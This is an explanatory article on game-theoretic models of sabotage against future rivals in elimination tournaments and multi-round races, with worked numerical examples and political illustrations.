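# Anticipatory sabotage of future rivals in multi-stage contests

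## What is a multi-stage contest, and what counts as sabotage of a future rival?

Anticipatory sabotage means attacking a competitor before facing them, or before they take the lead, because they could later become the strongest opponent. A political party may try to spoil the other party's primary election. A manager two promotions below the top may withhold help from a colleague in another department who looks likely to become the favourite. Economists study this behaviour with models of multi-round contests. Political scientists study a closely related case, in which a state strikes a rival's weapons program before it has produced a weapon. The same issue now arises for programs to build advanced AI.

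### Contests, effort and sabotage

A contest is a competition in which players spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize. In a job interview, for example, the candidates who lose do not get back the days they spent preparing. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics literature, also counts sports, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races and wars as contests, and divides the resources players spend into effort and sabotage. Effort improves a player's own performance, while sabotage deliberately lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning. A salesman who learns his product thoroughly is making an effort. An example of sabotage comes from the 1890s, when John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, employed men to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling the orders they had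 just placed.

The players' chances of winning add up to one, so any chance the victim loses goes to other players, and the saboteur hopes for a share large enough to make the sabotage worthwhile. Chowdhury and Gürtler use this motive to distinguish sabotage from spite and punishment, where the person doing the harm may expect no material gain. Conduct with this motive counts as sabotage whether or not it is legal. Examples include a lawful attack advertisement and a case they report from Microsoft, where employees ranked against one another withheld information from colleagues.

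### Contests with more than one round

In an elimination tournament, such as in tennis, the losers of each round drop out and the winners play each other in the next. Companies run similar contests. *Overconfidence in Elimination Contest* (Chen and Santos-Pinto, 2025) describes managers competing for senior executive posts, with the winners then competing to become chief executive. Seeding sets who meets whom in the first round. Tennis organisers, for example, put the two best players in opposite halves of the draw so that they cannot meet before the final. In a multi-round race, nobody is formally eliminated and positions carry over from round to round, as in a year-long sales competition where the monthly totals add up to decide a single bonus.

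Players in either format have to think about future rounds, and the standard method for this is backward induction, which means solving a game from its last round to its first. For example, a semi-finalist first works out what a final against each possible opponent would be worth to her, and then decides how hard to try in her own match and whether to meddle in the other semi-final.

A preventive attack is one a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, rather than to forestall an imminent attack. The usual example is bombing a reactor years before it could be used to make a bomb. An everyday equivalent is a supermarket chain starting a price war to stop a newcomer with one shop from opening fifty.

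### What a final is worth

Backward induction starts from a value for the last round. Many of the models calculate it by treating that round as an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest effort wins and no one recovers the effort they put in. Two architects who each draw up a full design for one commission are in roughly this position, since the loser has also done all the drawings.

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) characterise the equilibria of this game in *The all-pay auction with complete information*. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. Each player has a valuation, which is what winning is worth to that player. Valuations can also represent differences in ability. Suppose two players both think the prize is worth 40, but a unit of effort costs the first player 1 and the second player 4/3. Dividing the prize by the unit cost gives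 the second player a valuation of 30, and that player behaves exactly as if the prize were worth 30 and a unit of effort cost 1.

Call the valuations V1 and V2, with V1 at least as large as V2. Then:

- the stronger player expects a payoff of V1 − V2;
- the weaker player expects zero;
- the stronger player wins with probability 1 − V2/(2 × V1).

With valuations of 40 and 30, the stronger player expects 10 and wins 62.5 percent of the time.

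Neither player can settle on a fixed effort, because a rival who foresaw it would either go slightly higher or give up, so both randomise. The weaker player never exerts more than 30, which is all the prize is worth to her, so the stronger player never needs to either. In equilibrium, the stronger player picks any effort between 0 and 30 with equal likelihood. The weaker player gives up a quarter of the time and otherwise picks in the same way. If the stronger player chooses 18, he wins whenever the weaker player gives up (25 percent of all cases) and in 18/30 of the remaining cases (another 45 percent), for a total of 70 percent. That chance of winning is worth 28 to him, which leaves 10 after subtracting his effort. Any other effort up to 30 also leaves him with 10. If the weaker player chooses 18, she wins 60 percent of the time, which is worth 18 to her and exactly offsets her effort.

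The stronger finalist has a motive to sabotage a future rival because his expected payoff rises from 10 to 20 if his opponent values the prize at 20 instead of 30. Before the final, he would therefore spend up to 10 to be sure of facing the easier opponent. A player who will be the weaker finalist against any opponent always expects zero, so he gains nothing from changing whom he faces. In Amegashie and Runkel's four-player elimination model, whether the stronger player spends anything on sabotage depends on the seeding. The calculation also assumes that all players know each other's valuations, which is a strong assumption before the final has been played.

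### Why the ablest player draws most of the attacks

The natural comparison is a contest with a single prize and no later round. If it has only two players, a saboteur has one possible victim and gets the whole benefit. With a third player, the saboteur has to choose a target and no longer gets the whole benefit. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, credits the economist Kai Konrad with the point that weakening one rival also helps all the others, so sabotage becomes less worthwhile as the number of players grows.

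Chowdhury and Gürtler give the simplest argument for sabotaging the best rival. If a player believes one opponent will outperform all the others, her chance of winning is her chance of beating that opponent, so sabotaging anyone else is wasted effort.

The three-way duel, or "truel", follows the same logic. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* describes a version that the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, in which the players fire at one another's balloons. Before each shot, one of the surviving players is picked at random to fire. Suppose A hits 80 percent of the time, B 60 percent and C 40 percent. B and C both fire at A, since each would rather fight the last duel against the other. A fires at B, the more dangerous of the two. A's balloon is therefore the first to burst in about 56 percent of games. In the other 44 percent, A goes on to duel C and wins two times in three.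 Overall, A wins least often despite being the best shot, with 29.6 percent of games to B's 33.3 percent and C's 37 percent.

This result depends on the players' accuracies and on the rules. With accuracies of 90, 30 and 20 percent, the same calculation gives A, the best shot, about a 53 percent chance of winning, because A is likely to remove B before B or C lands a hit. If the players fire in a fixed order, C, the weakest shot, does best to shoot into the ground until A or B is out. In Ferguson's example with the original accuracies, this strategy gives C about a 48 percent chance of winning, averaged over whether A or B starts.

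Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, applied the idea to the workplace. Promotions are usually winner-take-all and based on relative performance, so members of an organisation can gain by damaging one another's work. Chen found that abler members are attacked more, and that the ablest might not have the best chance of promotion. In Chen's model, the harm from one more act of sabotage depends on how much the victim has already suffered, so the colleague with the highest expected output does not always suffer most.

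Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, dropped that feature and got a sharper result. In his benchmark case, a contestant's output is a function of her own effort, minus the sum of her rivals' sabotage, plus luck. The cost of sabotage depends only on a contestant's total sabotage, not on how she divides it among her rivals. In an interior equilibrium, where every contestant sabotages every rival at least a little, all contestants win with equal probability, however much their abilities differ.

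To prove this, suppose Ann is more likely to win than Bob, and Carla is sabotaging both. Carla can shift a little sabotage from Bob to Ann with no extra effort. This raises her chance of winning, because Ann is more likely to be the one who beats her, so reducing Ann's output by one unit turns a defeat into a win more often than reducing Bob's by the same amount. (This step requires a fairly mild condition on how luck is distributed.) Carla's original choice was therefore not optimal, and the situation was not an equilibrium. Any saboteur with two rivals would keep shifting sabotage toward the likelier winner until their chances were equal.

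The result that all contestants are equally likely to win depends a good deal on the equilibrium being interior. In an example where contestants differ only in their costs, Münster shows that one strong contestant and two weaker ones cannot be in an interior equilibrium if the weaker ones' costs are more than 1.6 times hers. When one contestant is that much better, the others direct all their sabotage at her, but she is still the most likely to win. Their sabotage narrows her advantage without reversing it, whereas in the three-way duel the advantage is reversed. The single prize matters too, since Hsueh finds in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* that several prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker opponents. The tendency to attack the ablest contestant is robust enough to serve as a benchmark, but equal chances for all is a special case.

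### Current opponent, current leader, future rival

In a one-round contest, the most dangerous rival poses an immediate threat. With several rounds, a saboteur can have three different people in mind, and discussions of sabotage often fail to distinguish between them.

The current opponent is the player one must beat in this round, such as the striker a defender fouls. The current leader is the player in the best position so far, such as the colleague who is ahead in the sales competition in November. A future rival is a player one does not face now but may face in a later round, and who need not be ahead of anybody yet. Münster discusses future rivals in elimination tournaments. Semi-finalists want a weak opponent in the final, so they have a reason to sabotage the stronger player in the other semi-final. They can also do this indirectly, by helping the weaker player win. Anticipatory sabotage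 covers direct and indirect attacks on future rivals, as well as attacks on a player whom others expect to lead, made before anyone has a lead. It does not cover fouls on the current opponent or attacks on whoever is already ahead.

The two standard political examples come from *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005). The first, from a footnote of Chen's, is Mario Cuomo, the former governor of New York. For years people considered him a top contender for the US presidency, but he then faded from the scene because, in Chen's words, "too many people had seen him as a potential rival". The example illustrates the idea, but it is weak evidence because Chen identifies neither an attacker nor an attack in that remark.

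Amegashie and Runkel's other example is Howard Dean, long a top candidate for the Democratic nomination in 2004. Dean was a current opponent to John Kerry, who also sought the nomination. To President George W. Bush he was a future rival, and arguably a more dangerous one than Kerry, because he had strongly opposed the Iraq war. Amegashie and Runkel write that negative reports in Bush-friendly media during the primary campaign in autumn 2003 reduced Dean's chance of the nomination. In a footnote they concede that it is difficult to say whether such sabotage stopped him or whether he simply found too few supporters among Democrats. Dean said that he was sabotaged, and some Bush supporters had discussed spoiling the Democratic primary so that the worst candidate would win it, but neither fact shows that sabotage stopped him. Because Dean never faced Bush, nobody can check whether he would have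 been a stronger candidate than Kerry.

In the same election, some traditional Republican donors gave money both to Bush and to Ralph Nader, an independent who could draw votes away from Kerry. Amegashie and Runkel class this as indirect sabotage but not as sabotage of a potential rival, because the donors were targeting Kerry, who was already Bush's opponent.

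## Who attacks in an elimination tournament before the finalists are known?

In a one-round contest, the most able player is usually the target of sabotage. Amegashie and Runkel show that an elimination tournament can reverse this. Under one pairing of the semi-finalists, only the most able player attacks, sabotaging the second most able before the first match, while the weakest player receives help.

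Amegashie and Runkel's model has four players, numbered from strongest to weakest, and everyone knows their valuations, V1 > V2 > V3 > V4. Before the semi-finals, each player can spend resources on helping the weaker player in the other semi-final. If player 1 spends 2.5 on player 4, winning the semi-final becomes worth 2.5 more to player 4. Amegashie and Runkel treat this indirect sabotage as equivalent to weakening the stronger semi-finalist directly. Nobody can sabotage their own semi-final opponent. The two semi-finals then take place at the same time, and both they and the final are all-pay auctions.

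### The tournament without sabotage

The tournament model comes from *Optimal Seedings in Elimination Tournaments* (Groh, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2008), which first circulated in 2003. Each finalist also receives a small payment, whatever the result of the final. Without it, some semi-finalists would have nothing to play for, and the semi-finals would have no equilibrium. The results describe what happens as this payment shrinks towards zero.

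Suppose players 1, 2, 3 and 4 have valuations of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the semi-finals match player 1 against player 3 and player 2 against player 4. In the final, the stronger player again earns the gap between the two valuations, so player 1 would earn 10 against player 2 and 30 against player 4. Player 2 would earn 10 against player 3 and nothing against player 1. Player 3 would earn 10 against player 4 and nothing against player 2. Player 4 would earn nothing against either opponent.

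Without sabotage, players 1 and 2 are almost certain to reach the final. However, winning the semi-final is worth very little to player 2, because she expects to meet player 1 in the final and earn nothing there. She still beats player 4 because she has a small chance of meeting player 3 instead. As the payment to finalists shrinks, the value of that chance shrinks more slowly than the payment, which is all player 4 can gain by winning. Since players 2 and 4 are both competing for almost nothing, a small amount of outside help can decide their match.

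### Who gains from changing the other semi-final

Player 1 would gain V2 − V4, or 20 in the example, from meeting player 4 instead of player 2. Player 2 would gain V2 − V3, or 10, from meeting player 3 instead of player 1. Player 3 would gain V3 − V4, also 10, from meeting player 4 instead of player 2. Player 4 would gain nothing, whoever she met.

Amegashie and Runkel attribute player 1's sabotage to her larger gain, but she cannot keep all of it. If player 4 becomes more likely to reach the final, player 3 also has more to play for and fights player 1 harder in their semi-final. This extra competition reduces player 1's expected payoff by as much as player 3 stands to gain. Her net benefit from meeting player 4 is therefore (V2 − V4) − (V3 − V4), or V2 − V3. In the example this is 10, not 20. If players 2 and 3 are equally strong, her net benefit is zero, and Amegashie and Runkel find that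 nobody sabotages under any pairing.

Player 3 has a motive to sabotage, but he remains the weaker player in his semi-final and expects a payoff of zero there, so any effort he put into sabotage would be a loss. For sabotage to help player 2, it would have to make player 3 a real threat to player 1. The effort required would outweigh her gain as long as V1 − V2 is at least as large as V2 − V3, which Amegashie and Runkel assume.

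Under that condition they derive an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that each player chooses a definite amount of sabotage instead of randomising, in which only player 1 sabotages. When the gaps between neighbouring valuations all equal some amount x, the solution is simple, and it is the only equilibrium in pure strategies:

- Player 1 spends x/4 on helping player 4.
- Player 4 beats player 2 with probability 0.707 (one divided by the square root of 2).
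- Player 1's expected payoff rises from x to about 1.457x.

### The example worked through

With valuations of 40, 30, 20 and 10, x is 10. Let q be the chance that player 4 beats player 2, and r the chance that player 3 beats player 1. If player 1 spends s on helping player 4, winning a semi-final is worth:

- 10 + 20q to player 1;
- 10r to player 2;
- 10q to player 3;
- s to player 4, who plays only for the help.

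The all-pay auction formula for winning chances gives r = 10q / (2 × (10 + 20q)) for the first semi-final and, once s exceeds 10r, q = 1 − 10r / (2s) for the second. With s = 2.5, both equations hold when q is 0.707 and r is 0.146. Player 1's expected payoff is the semi-final's value to her, minus its value to player 3, minus her spending. This equals 10 + 10q − s, or about 14.6, up from 10.

The same formulas show why player 1 stops at 2.5. Spending 1.25 would give player 4 an even chance against player 2 and raise player 1's payoff to 13.75. Spending 5 would give player 4 an 84 percent chance, but player 1's payoff would be only 13.4. The first units of help have the largest effect because player 2 has so little reason to fight for a place in the final.

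Helping player 4 makes player 1's own semi-final harder, because player 3 now sees a good chance of an easy final. Player 1's chance of reaching the final drops from nearly 100 percent to 85 percent, but her chance of winning the title rises to 68.4 percent. Amegashie and Runkel do not report title chances, so this figure is a new calculation from their formulas. Player 1 meets player 4 in the final 60.4 percent of the time and wins 87.5 percent of those finals. She meets player 2 another 25 percent of the time and wins 62.5 percent of those.

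| Player (valuation) | Reaches the final: without → with sabotage | Wins the title: without → with sabotage | Expected payoff: without → with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40) | nearly 100% → 85% | 62.5% → 68.4% | 10 → 14.6 |
| 2 (30) | nearly 100% → 29% | 37.5% → 12.2% | about 0 → 0 |
| 3 (20) | almost never → 15% | about 0% → 9.2% | about 0 → 0 |
| 4 (10) | almost never → 71% | about 0% → 10.1% | about 0 → 1.0 |

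Player 2 loses two-thirds of her chance of the title, but her expected payoff hardly changes, because without sabotage she would have spent about as much effort in the final as her chance of winning was worth. Amegashie and Runkel correctly say that she prefers a tournament without sabotage because her payoff there is positive, but that payoff shrinks towards zero as the payment to finalists does. The attack does much more damage to a player who values the title for its own sake.

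This differs from Chen's promotion model, in which an abler player sabotages only if less able players do too. In that model the ablest player also cannot benefit from sabotage being possible, whereas player 1 does here.

An organiser who values effort would oppose sabotage. It raises expected effort in the semi-finals from almost nothing to 5.7, but it often makes the final a mismatch, and expected effort there falls from 26.25 to 11.8. Total expected effort falls by a third, from 26.25 to about 17.6. Amegashie and Runkel prove that total effort falls whenever the gaps are equal, though they do not work out this example.

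### Other pairings

If players 1 and 2 meet in one semi-final and players 3 and 4 in the other, nobody sabotages. Players 3 and 4 would earn nothing in the final against either opponent. Players 1 and 2 would both rather meet player 4 than player 3, but the change is worth the same to each. In the example, an assured final against player 4 would be worth 30 to player 1 and 20 to player 2, while one against player 3 would be worth 20 and 10. Player 1 can expect to keep only the difference between the two players' values from the semi-final, which is 10 in both cases. This result holds for any valuations in descending order and any size of payment to finalists.

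Amegashie and Runkel could not find the equilibrium when player 1 meets player 4 and player 2 meets player 3 in the semi-finals. Without sabotage, player 1 is almost certain to reach the final. Players 2 and 3 both expect to earn nothing against her there, so each wins their semi-final half the time, and player 1's payoff is 15. Even the slightest help for player 3 would ensure that he beats player 2, which would raise player 1's payoff to almost 20. There is therefore no equilibrium without sabotage.

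Player 1 also cannot be the only saboteur in equilibrium. If any positive amount of sabotage is enough to decide the other semi-final, half that amount is also enough, so she has no best amount to choose. Amegashie and Runkel also suggest intuitively that player 2 has more to gain than player 1, but their formal proof relies on this jump from no effect to a decisive one. They show that in any pure-strategy equilibrium, player 2 or player 3 must sabotage, and that if there is only one saboteur, it is player 2.

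The gap matters because Groh and colleagues describe this pairing, best player against worst, as the one organisers use most. It also gives the best player her highest chance of the title when nobody sabotages. The table applies their formulas to the same four valuations.

| Semi-finals | Player 1's title chance: without → with sabotage | Total effort: without → with sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 62.5% → 68.4% | 26.25 → 17.6 |
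| 1–2 and 3–4 | 56.9%, unchanged | 22.9, unchanged |
| 1–4 and 2–3 | 68.75% → unsolved | 20.6 → unsolved |

In the first pairing, sabotage gives player 1 nearly the same chance of winning the title as she would have had under the usual seeding without having to sabotage anyone. It also changes the organiser's choice of pairings. Groh and colleagues find that pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 produces the most effort, and that pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 is not the best on any of their criteria. But if players can sabotage, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 produces more effort in this example, 22.9 against 17.6.

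Groh and colleagues compared their predictions with regional college basketball tournaments in the United States between 1979 and 2003, grouping the tournaments by how the semi-finals happened to pair the last four teams. The highest-ranked of the four won 22 of 25 tournaments with pairings 1–4 and 2–3, 17 of 25 with 1–3 and 2–4, and 9 of 14 with 1–2 and 3–4. The advantage of the first pairing is significant only at the 10 percent level in their main estimate. Groh and colleagues acknowledge that simpler models, which give each match a fixed winning probability, also predict this advantage. The sabotage result further requires that semi-finalists try less hard when they expect a strong opponent in the final, which the study did not test because it had no good measure of effort in basketball.

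### How much depends on the assumptions

The payment to finalists affects the result a good deal, and most real tournaments pay the losing finalist something. If each finalist in the 40-30-20-10 example received 1, player 4 would have a real reason to try and would beat player 2 about 24 percent of the time even without help. Sabotage could then raise player 1's payoff from 12.4 to at most about 13.9, a gain of about 1.5 instead of 4.6. So a little sabotage is effective mainly because the model pays players almost nothing for reaching the final.

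Player 1 also has to know who the weaker player is. Similar assumptions are common well beyond economics. *Tournament Robustness via Redundancy* (2025), a computer-science paper, describes research on rigged draws, bribery and coalitions of players who lose on purpose in knockout tournaments, and notes that this research often assumes the manipulator knows who is likelier to win every possible match. In the example, modest doubt would not stop player 1. Suppose the other players know all the valuations, but she is unsure which of the two players in the other semi-final is weaker. Spending 2.5 on the wrong one leaves her with 7.5, since player 2 was going to win anyway. Spending it on the right one gives her 14.6. She gains on average if she is right more than about 35 percent of the time, so she would gain even if she chose between them at random.

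The tournament changes if all four players know only their own valuations. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (2023) reports a four-player version of this kind that Zhang solved in 2008, in which players choose bids but do not sabotage. The equilibrium depends on whether the finalists learn each other's valuations or only each other's winning bids. With private valuations, a semi-finalist might hold back to look weak, and helping a player might reveal what the helper believes about her. Neither can happen in Amegashie and Runkel's model.

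The bracket must be set before the sabotage takes place. If player 1 had to act before a random draw, helping player 4 would benefit player 1 only if player 4 then drew player 2. If player 4 drew player 3, the help would be wasted, and if player 4 drew player 1, player 1 would have helped her own opponent. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (2022) reports a similar effect in tournaments with a group stage followed by knockout rounds. When a random draw decides the first knockout opponent, every team wants to win its group. When the bracket is set in advance and more than one team per group qualifies, a team can sometimes gain by losing.

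The order of play also matters. Sela (2023), in *Elimination Games*, compares first-round matches held at the same time with matches held one after the other. Players expect the same payoffs either way if their second-round payoffs can be separated into a part that depends on their own ability and a part that depends on the other player's. But the model does not fit a final between rivals, because Sela assumes that a stronger partner or opponent in the second round raises a player's payoff, as it might for politicians from different districts who go on to represent the same party.

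In the 40-30-20-10 example, the order of the semi-finals makes a large difference. Suppose players 1 and 3 play first and player 1 wins. Players 2 and 4 then know that neither of them can earn anything in the final. If player 1 can offer help at that point, a tiny amount is enough to put player 4 through, and player 1's payoff approaches 30. Waiting until her own place is secure takes fewer resources and is more effective than attacking beforehand, as long as the other semi-final is still to come.

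In the model, the effects of sabotage disappear before the final. This suits player 1, who can strengthen player 4 for one match and then face her at her original strength. If the 2.5 carried over in full, player 4 would value the title at 12.5, and player 1 would earn 27.5 against her instead of 30. Lasting damage to player 2 would help player 1, because player 2 would be easier to beat if she reached the final. Helping the weaker player and hurting the stronger one are therefore interchangeable only when neither effect lasts.

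The condition that V1 − V2 be at least V2 − V3 rules out cases where the favourite is only just ahead of the second player and the third is well behind. The example just meets this condition, since both gaps are 10. Sabotage is more attractive when the favourite is further ahead. If player 1's valuation were 60, she would spend only 1.9, player 4 would beat player 2 about 78 percent of the time, and player 1's payoff would rise from 30 to 35.9.

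If player 1's valuation were 32, player 2 would also have a serious motive to get player 1 out before the final. If player 1 did nothing, player 2 could spend about 3.2 on helping player 3, who would then beat player 1 in 68 percent of their matches. This would raise player 2's payoff from about zero to 3.7. Player 1 would then have reason to respond. Amegashie and Runkel leave this case to future research, so their model is least informative about two close rivals at the top, each of whom could want the other eliminated early.

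### When players can sabotage only the opponent they face

Amegashie and Runkel's paper appeared in a journal in 2007, and about two dozen later works cite it. Judging by their titles, only one of these, Klunover's *When sabotage fails* (2021), is about sabotage in an elimination tournament. Klunover asks whether an ethical person can rise through a party or a company when some of her peers are unethical, but the players in this tournament cannot sabotage rivals in other matches.

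Klunover's tournament has two "hawks", who are willing to sabotage, and two "doves", who refuse on principle. The prize is worth the same to all four. Each hawk meets a dove in a semi-final, and the winners meet in the final. A hawk's sabotage subtracts from the effort of the opponent in the current match. Luck also matters, so the player with the higher effort does not always win.

Sabotage gives a hawk no advantage in the final, because her opponent expects it and works just enough harder to offset it. Each finalist therefore wins half the time, whatever their types. But the hawk has still spent effort on sabotage, so against any given opponent, a place in the final is worth less to her than to a dove. A dove therefore tries harder than a hawk in the semi-final and is more likely to get through. For the same reason, a lone dove among three hawks is more likely to win the title than any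 one of the hawks.

The doves' advantage is small. In one example from the working-paper version, *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020), the prize is 80 and sabotage of s costs s³/12, so each hawk in the final chooses s = 2 at a cost of two-thirds of a unit. Klunover puts the chance that a dove wins the tournament at 53.4 percent, but the paper's own equation for the semi-finals gives about 50.9 percent. A second example, with a different form of luck, gives 50.5 percent. The result also requires a prize large enough to make the final worthwhile for a hawk, because her sabotage there does not depend on the size of the prize. It compares players of equal ability, so it doesn't show whether a talented hawk would beat a mediocre dove.

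Both hawks and doves would rather face a dove in the final, so every semi-finalist would benefit if a dove won the other match. In the first example, a finalist who faces a hawk needs 2 extra units of effort to offset the sabotage. Players in Klunover's tournament cannot act on this preference. If they could help someone in the other semi-final, as in Amegashie and Runkel's tournament, a reputation for sabotage could make a player a target even if she were no more able than the others.

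## When do rivals hold their attacks until the last round?

The strongest player in Amegashie and Runkel's tournament attacks early because the loser of a semi-final is eliminated. In a multi-round race nobody drops out, so players who fall behind can still win and the leader still has to face every rival. Gürtler and Münster (2010), in *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, show that this can remove the reason to attack early. Three players who start level may all wait until the last round to sabotage anyone, and may not work until then either. Early attacks are worthwhile when two players are ahead of a third and can put that player out of contention.

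### How the race works

Three players compete over two rounds for one prize, V, like three salespeople competing for a bonus over two quarters. In each round, a player can work, which moves her one step forward, and can sabotage at most one rival, which moves that rival one step back. All three choose at the same time, see the standings after the first round, and then choose again. Whoever is furthest forward at the end wins, and players who tie for first have equal chances of winning.

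Gürtler and Münster assume that each act of sabotage costs k, which is less than one-eighteenth of the prize. Work is free, and players work unless it would strictly lower their payoff. Assuming free work is unrealistic but useful, because it rules out saving effort as a reason to stay idle. The examples below use a prize of 90 and a sabotage cost of 3.

In the last round everyone works, since a step forward can no longer provoke an attack later. The standings determine who sabotages whom:

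| Standings before the last round | Sabotage in the last round | Payoffs | With V = 90 and k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three level | Each player hits one rival, in a circle | V/3 − k each | 27 each |
| Two tied leaders, third player one step behind | Leaders hit each other; third player hits one of them at random | Leaders V/4 − k; third V/2 − k | Leaders 19.5; third 42 |
| Two tied leaders, third player two or more steps behind | Leaders hit each other | Leaders V/2 − k; third 0 | Leaders 42; third 0 |
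| Leader one step ahead of two tied rivals | Both rivals hit the leader | Leader 0; rivals V/2 − k | Leader 0; rivals 42 |
| Leader, second and third each one step apart | Leader hits second; second and third hit leader | V/3 − k each | 27 each |
| Leader one step ahead of second, third two or more steps further back | Leader usually hits second; second occasionally hits leader | Leader V − k; others 0 | Leader 87; others 0 |
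| Leader two steps ahead of two tied rivals | Both rivals hit the leader, who hits one of them at random | Leader V/2 − k; rivals V/4 − k | Leader 42; rivals 19.5 |
| Leader two steps ahead of second, third further back | None | Leader V; others 0 | Leader 90; others 0 |
| Leader three or more steps ahead | None | Leader V; others 0 | Leader 90; others 0 |

A sole leader who is one step ahead of two tied rivals loses. Both sabotage her, which puts her one step behind, and she cannot pull both of them back. Each rival then wins half the time. Neither would hold back to save the 3, because that would leave a three-way tie worth 30 to her instead of 42.

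By contrast, a player one step behind two tied leaders wins half the time, while each leader wins only a quarter of the time. The leaders sabotage each other, which brings them both level with her, and her own attack then leaves one of them with no chance of winning.

A longer lead is safer. A leader who is three steps ahead would still win by a step if both rivals sabotaged her, so neither does. A two-step lead is also safe if the third player is further back than the second. Two attacks would bring the leader level with the second player, but the third player could not win even then and will not pay 3 to help someone else.

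### Why nobody moves from a level start

Suppose all three players start level and stay idle in the first round. They are still level before the last round, so each expects 27. A player who considers doing something else in the first round has three options:

- If she works, she takes a one-step lead over two tied rivals, and her payoff falls to 0.
- If she sabotages a rival without working, she ends up tied for the lead with the victim one step behind. That is worth 19.5, or 16.5 after the cost of the attack.
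- If she does both, the three players are one step apart. That is worth 27, or 24 after the cost of the attack.

All three options are worse than 27, so staying idle is an equilibrium. Working would not hurt her directly, but it would make her the target in the next round. In his study of one-round contests, Münster had already suggested that people who expect sabotage have little reason to invest in their own skills. Staying idle in the first round is an extreme case of this.

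The possibility of sabotage lowers each player's expected payoff by only 3. If sabotage were impossible, or cost more than a third of the prize, all three players would work in both rounds and each would expect 30. An organiser who values the steps forward loses much more. The players take three steps in total instead of six, all in the last round, and sabotage cancels all three.

### Why two leaders attack a laggard

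Now suppose players 1 and 2 start tied, one step ahead of player 3. The main target is the player in last place, unlike in most one-round contests.

If everyone works in the first round and nobody sabotages, the gap stays at one step. Player 3 then enters the last round with a 50 percent chance of winning, and each leader expects only 19.5. A single attack on player 3 widens the gap to two steps, which puts her out of contention and raises what each leader expects to 42. Player 3 is therefore the most dangerous future rival despite being last in the standings, and attacking her is worthwhile because the effect cannot be reversed in the last round.

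It is still uncertain who will attack. If only one leader did, player 3 could hit back at either leader. The players would then be one step apart, and player 3 would have a one-in-three chance of winning. If both leaders were certain to attack, player 3 would have no chance and would not hit back, so either leader could save the 3 it would spend on an attack by leaving it to the other. Gürtler and Münster therefore find an equilibrium in which all three players randomise.

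Let x be the probability that each leader attacks player 3. Hitting back helps player 3 only if exactly one leader attacks, which happens with probability 2x(1 − x). In that case it raises her payoff from 0 to 27. If both leaders attack she gets nothing either way, and if neither does she gets 42 either way. She is willing to randomise when the expected gain equals the cost:

2x(1 − x) × 27 = 3

This gives x = 0.941. (The equation's other solution, 0.059, would require player 3 to attack with a total probability above one.) For any prize and cost that meet the assumptions, the formula is

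x = 1/2 + √(1/4 − k / (2(V/3 − k))).

Player 3 attacks each leader with a probability y that makes the leaders willing to randomise too:

y = (k − (V/4)(1 − x)) / ((V/3 + k)(2x − 1))

In the example, y is 0.057. If player 3 never hit back, a leader would be indifferent about attacking when the other leader attacked 87 percent of the time. The small risk of retaliation gives a second attack some value as insurance, so both leaders are willing to attack 94 percent of the time.

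These attacks push player 3 back by 1.88 steps on average, while each leader loses only 0.057 of a step. Gürtler and Münster do not report the players' chances of winning, but their formulas imply that player 3's chance falls from 50 percent to about 0.6 percent. Each leader expects a payoff of about 39, twice what they would get if nobody attacked in the first round.

### More players and more rounds

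A race with three players and single steps is a very simple case, so Gürtler and Münster also study a contest with three or more players and two or more rounds. Players can differ in ability, and they choose how much to work and how much to sabotage each rival. Work now has a cost, and each extra unit of work or sabotage costs more than the last. A player's final output is her starting position plus all her work, minus all the sabotage she has suffered, plus luck, which the players learn only after the last round.

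Gürtler and Münster assume that, whatever happened in earlier rounds (leaving aside ruinously expensive choices), the last round has an interior equilibrium, in which everyone sabotages everyone. Under this assumption, nobody works or sabotages before the last round in any subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning one where each player's plan remains the best choice from every point in the game onwards.

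By Münster's equal-chances result, a player who builds an early lead still wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of players. Her costs in the last round don't change either. She works until one more unit of work costs gV, and sabotages until one more unit of sabotage costs gV/(n − 1). Here V is the value of winning, and g is the increase in her chance of winning from one more unit of output when all players are level. Earlier rounds don't affect g, because it depends only on the number of players and the distribution of luck.

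Early work or sabotage therefore has a cost but doesn't change the final odds or the final costs. The best amount is zero in the second-to-last round and, by the same argument, in each round before it.

For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carla each have costs that lead them to choose 6 units of sabotage in the last round. If they start that round level, each suffers 6 units. If Ann starts with a lead of 3, Bob and Carla each aim 4 units at her and 2 at each other, while Ann aims 3 at each of them. Ann then suffers 8 units and the others suffer 5 each, so her lead disappears.

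The same thing happens to early sabotage. If Ann sets Bob back by 3 units in the first round, the players shift their later attacks away from him. Bob suffers 4 units in the last round, while Ann and Carla suffer 7 each, so all three are level again. Ann has spent effort on an attack that achieved nothing.

Bob and Carla cannot correct a lead greater than 9, because Ann then stays ahead even when they direct all 12 of their units at her. The last round then has no interior equilibrium, and the argument fails. This is also why Gürtler and Münster cannot use the general model to study attacks on a laggard. Those attacks work by putting someone out of the race, which makes the general model intractable.

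### An equilibrium in which everyone works early

When all three players start level, the race has another equilibrium, in which they all work in the first round. This equilibrium relies on the players behaving differently in the last round.

Suppose one player stays idle while the other two work. She is then one step behind two tied leaders, a position worth 42 in the table above. But the last round also has an equilibrium in which she sabotages one leader, that leader sabotages the second leader, and the second leader sabotages a rival at random. In that equilibrium the idle player gets 19.5, compared with 27 if she had worked. If the players expect this, none of them wants to stay idle. Similar expectations can deter first-round sabotage.

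Gürtler and Münster find this equilibrium less plausible because they think players naturally attack whoever is ahead. Sabotaging a player in last place makes sense only if the saboteur is fairly sure that the others will cancel the leader's advantage. If players always attack a rival who is ahead, the equilibrium with early work breaks down.

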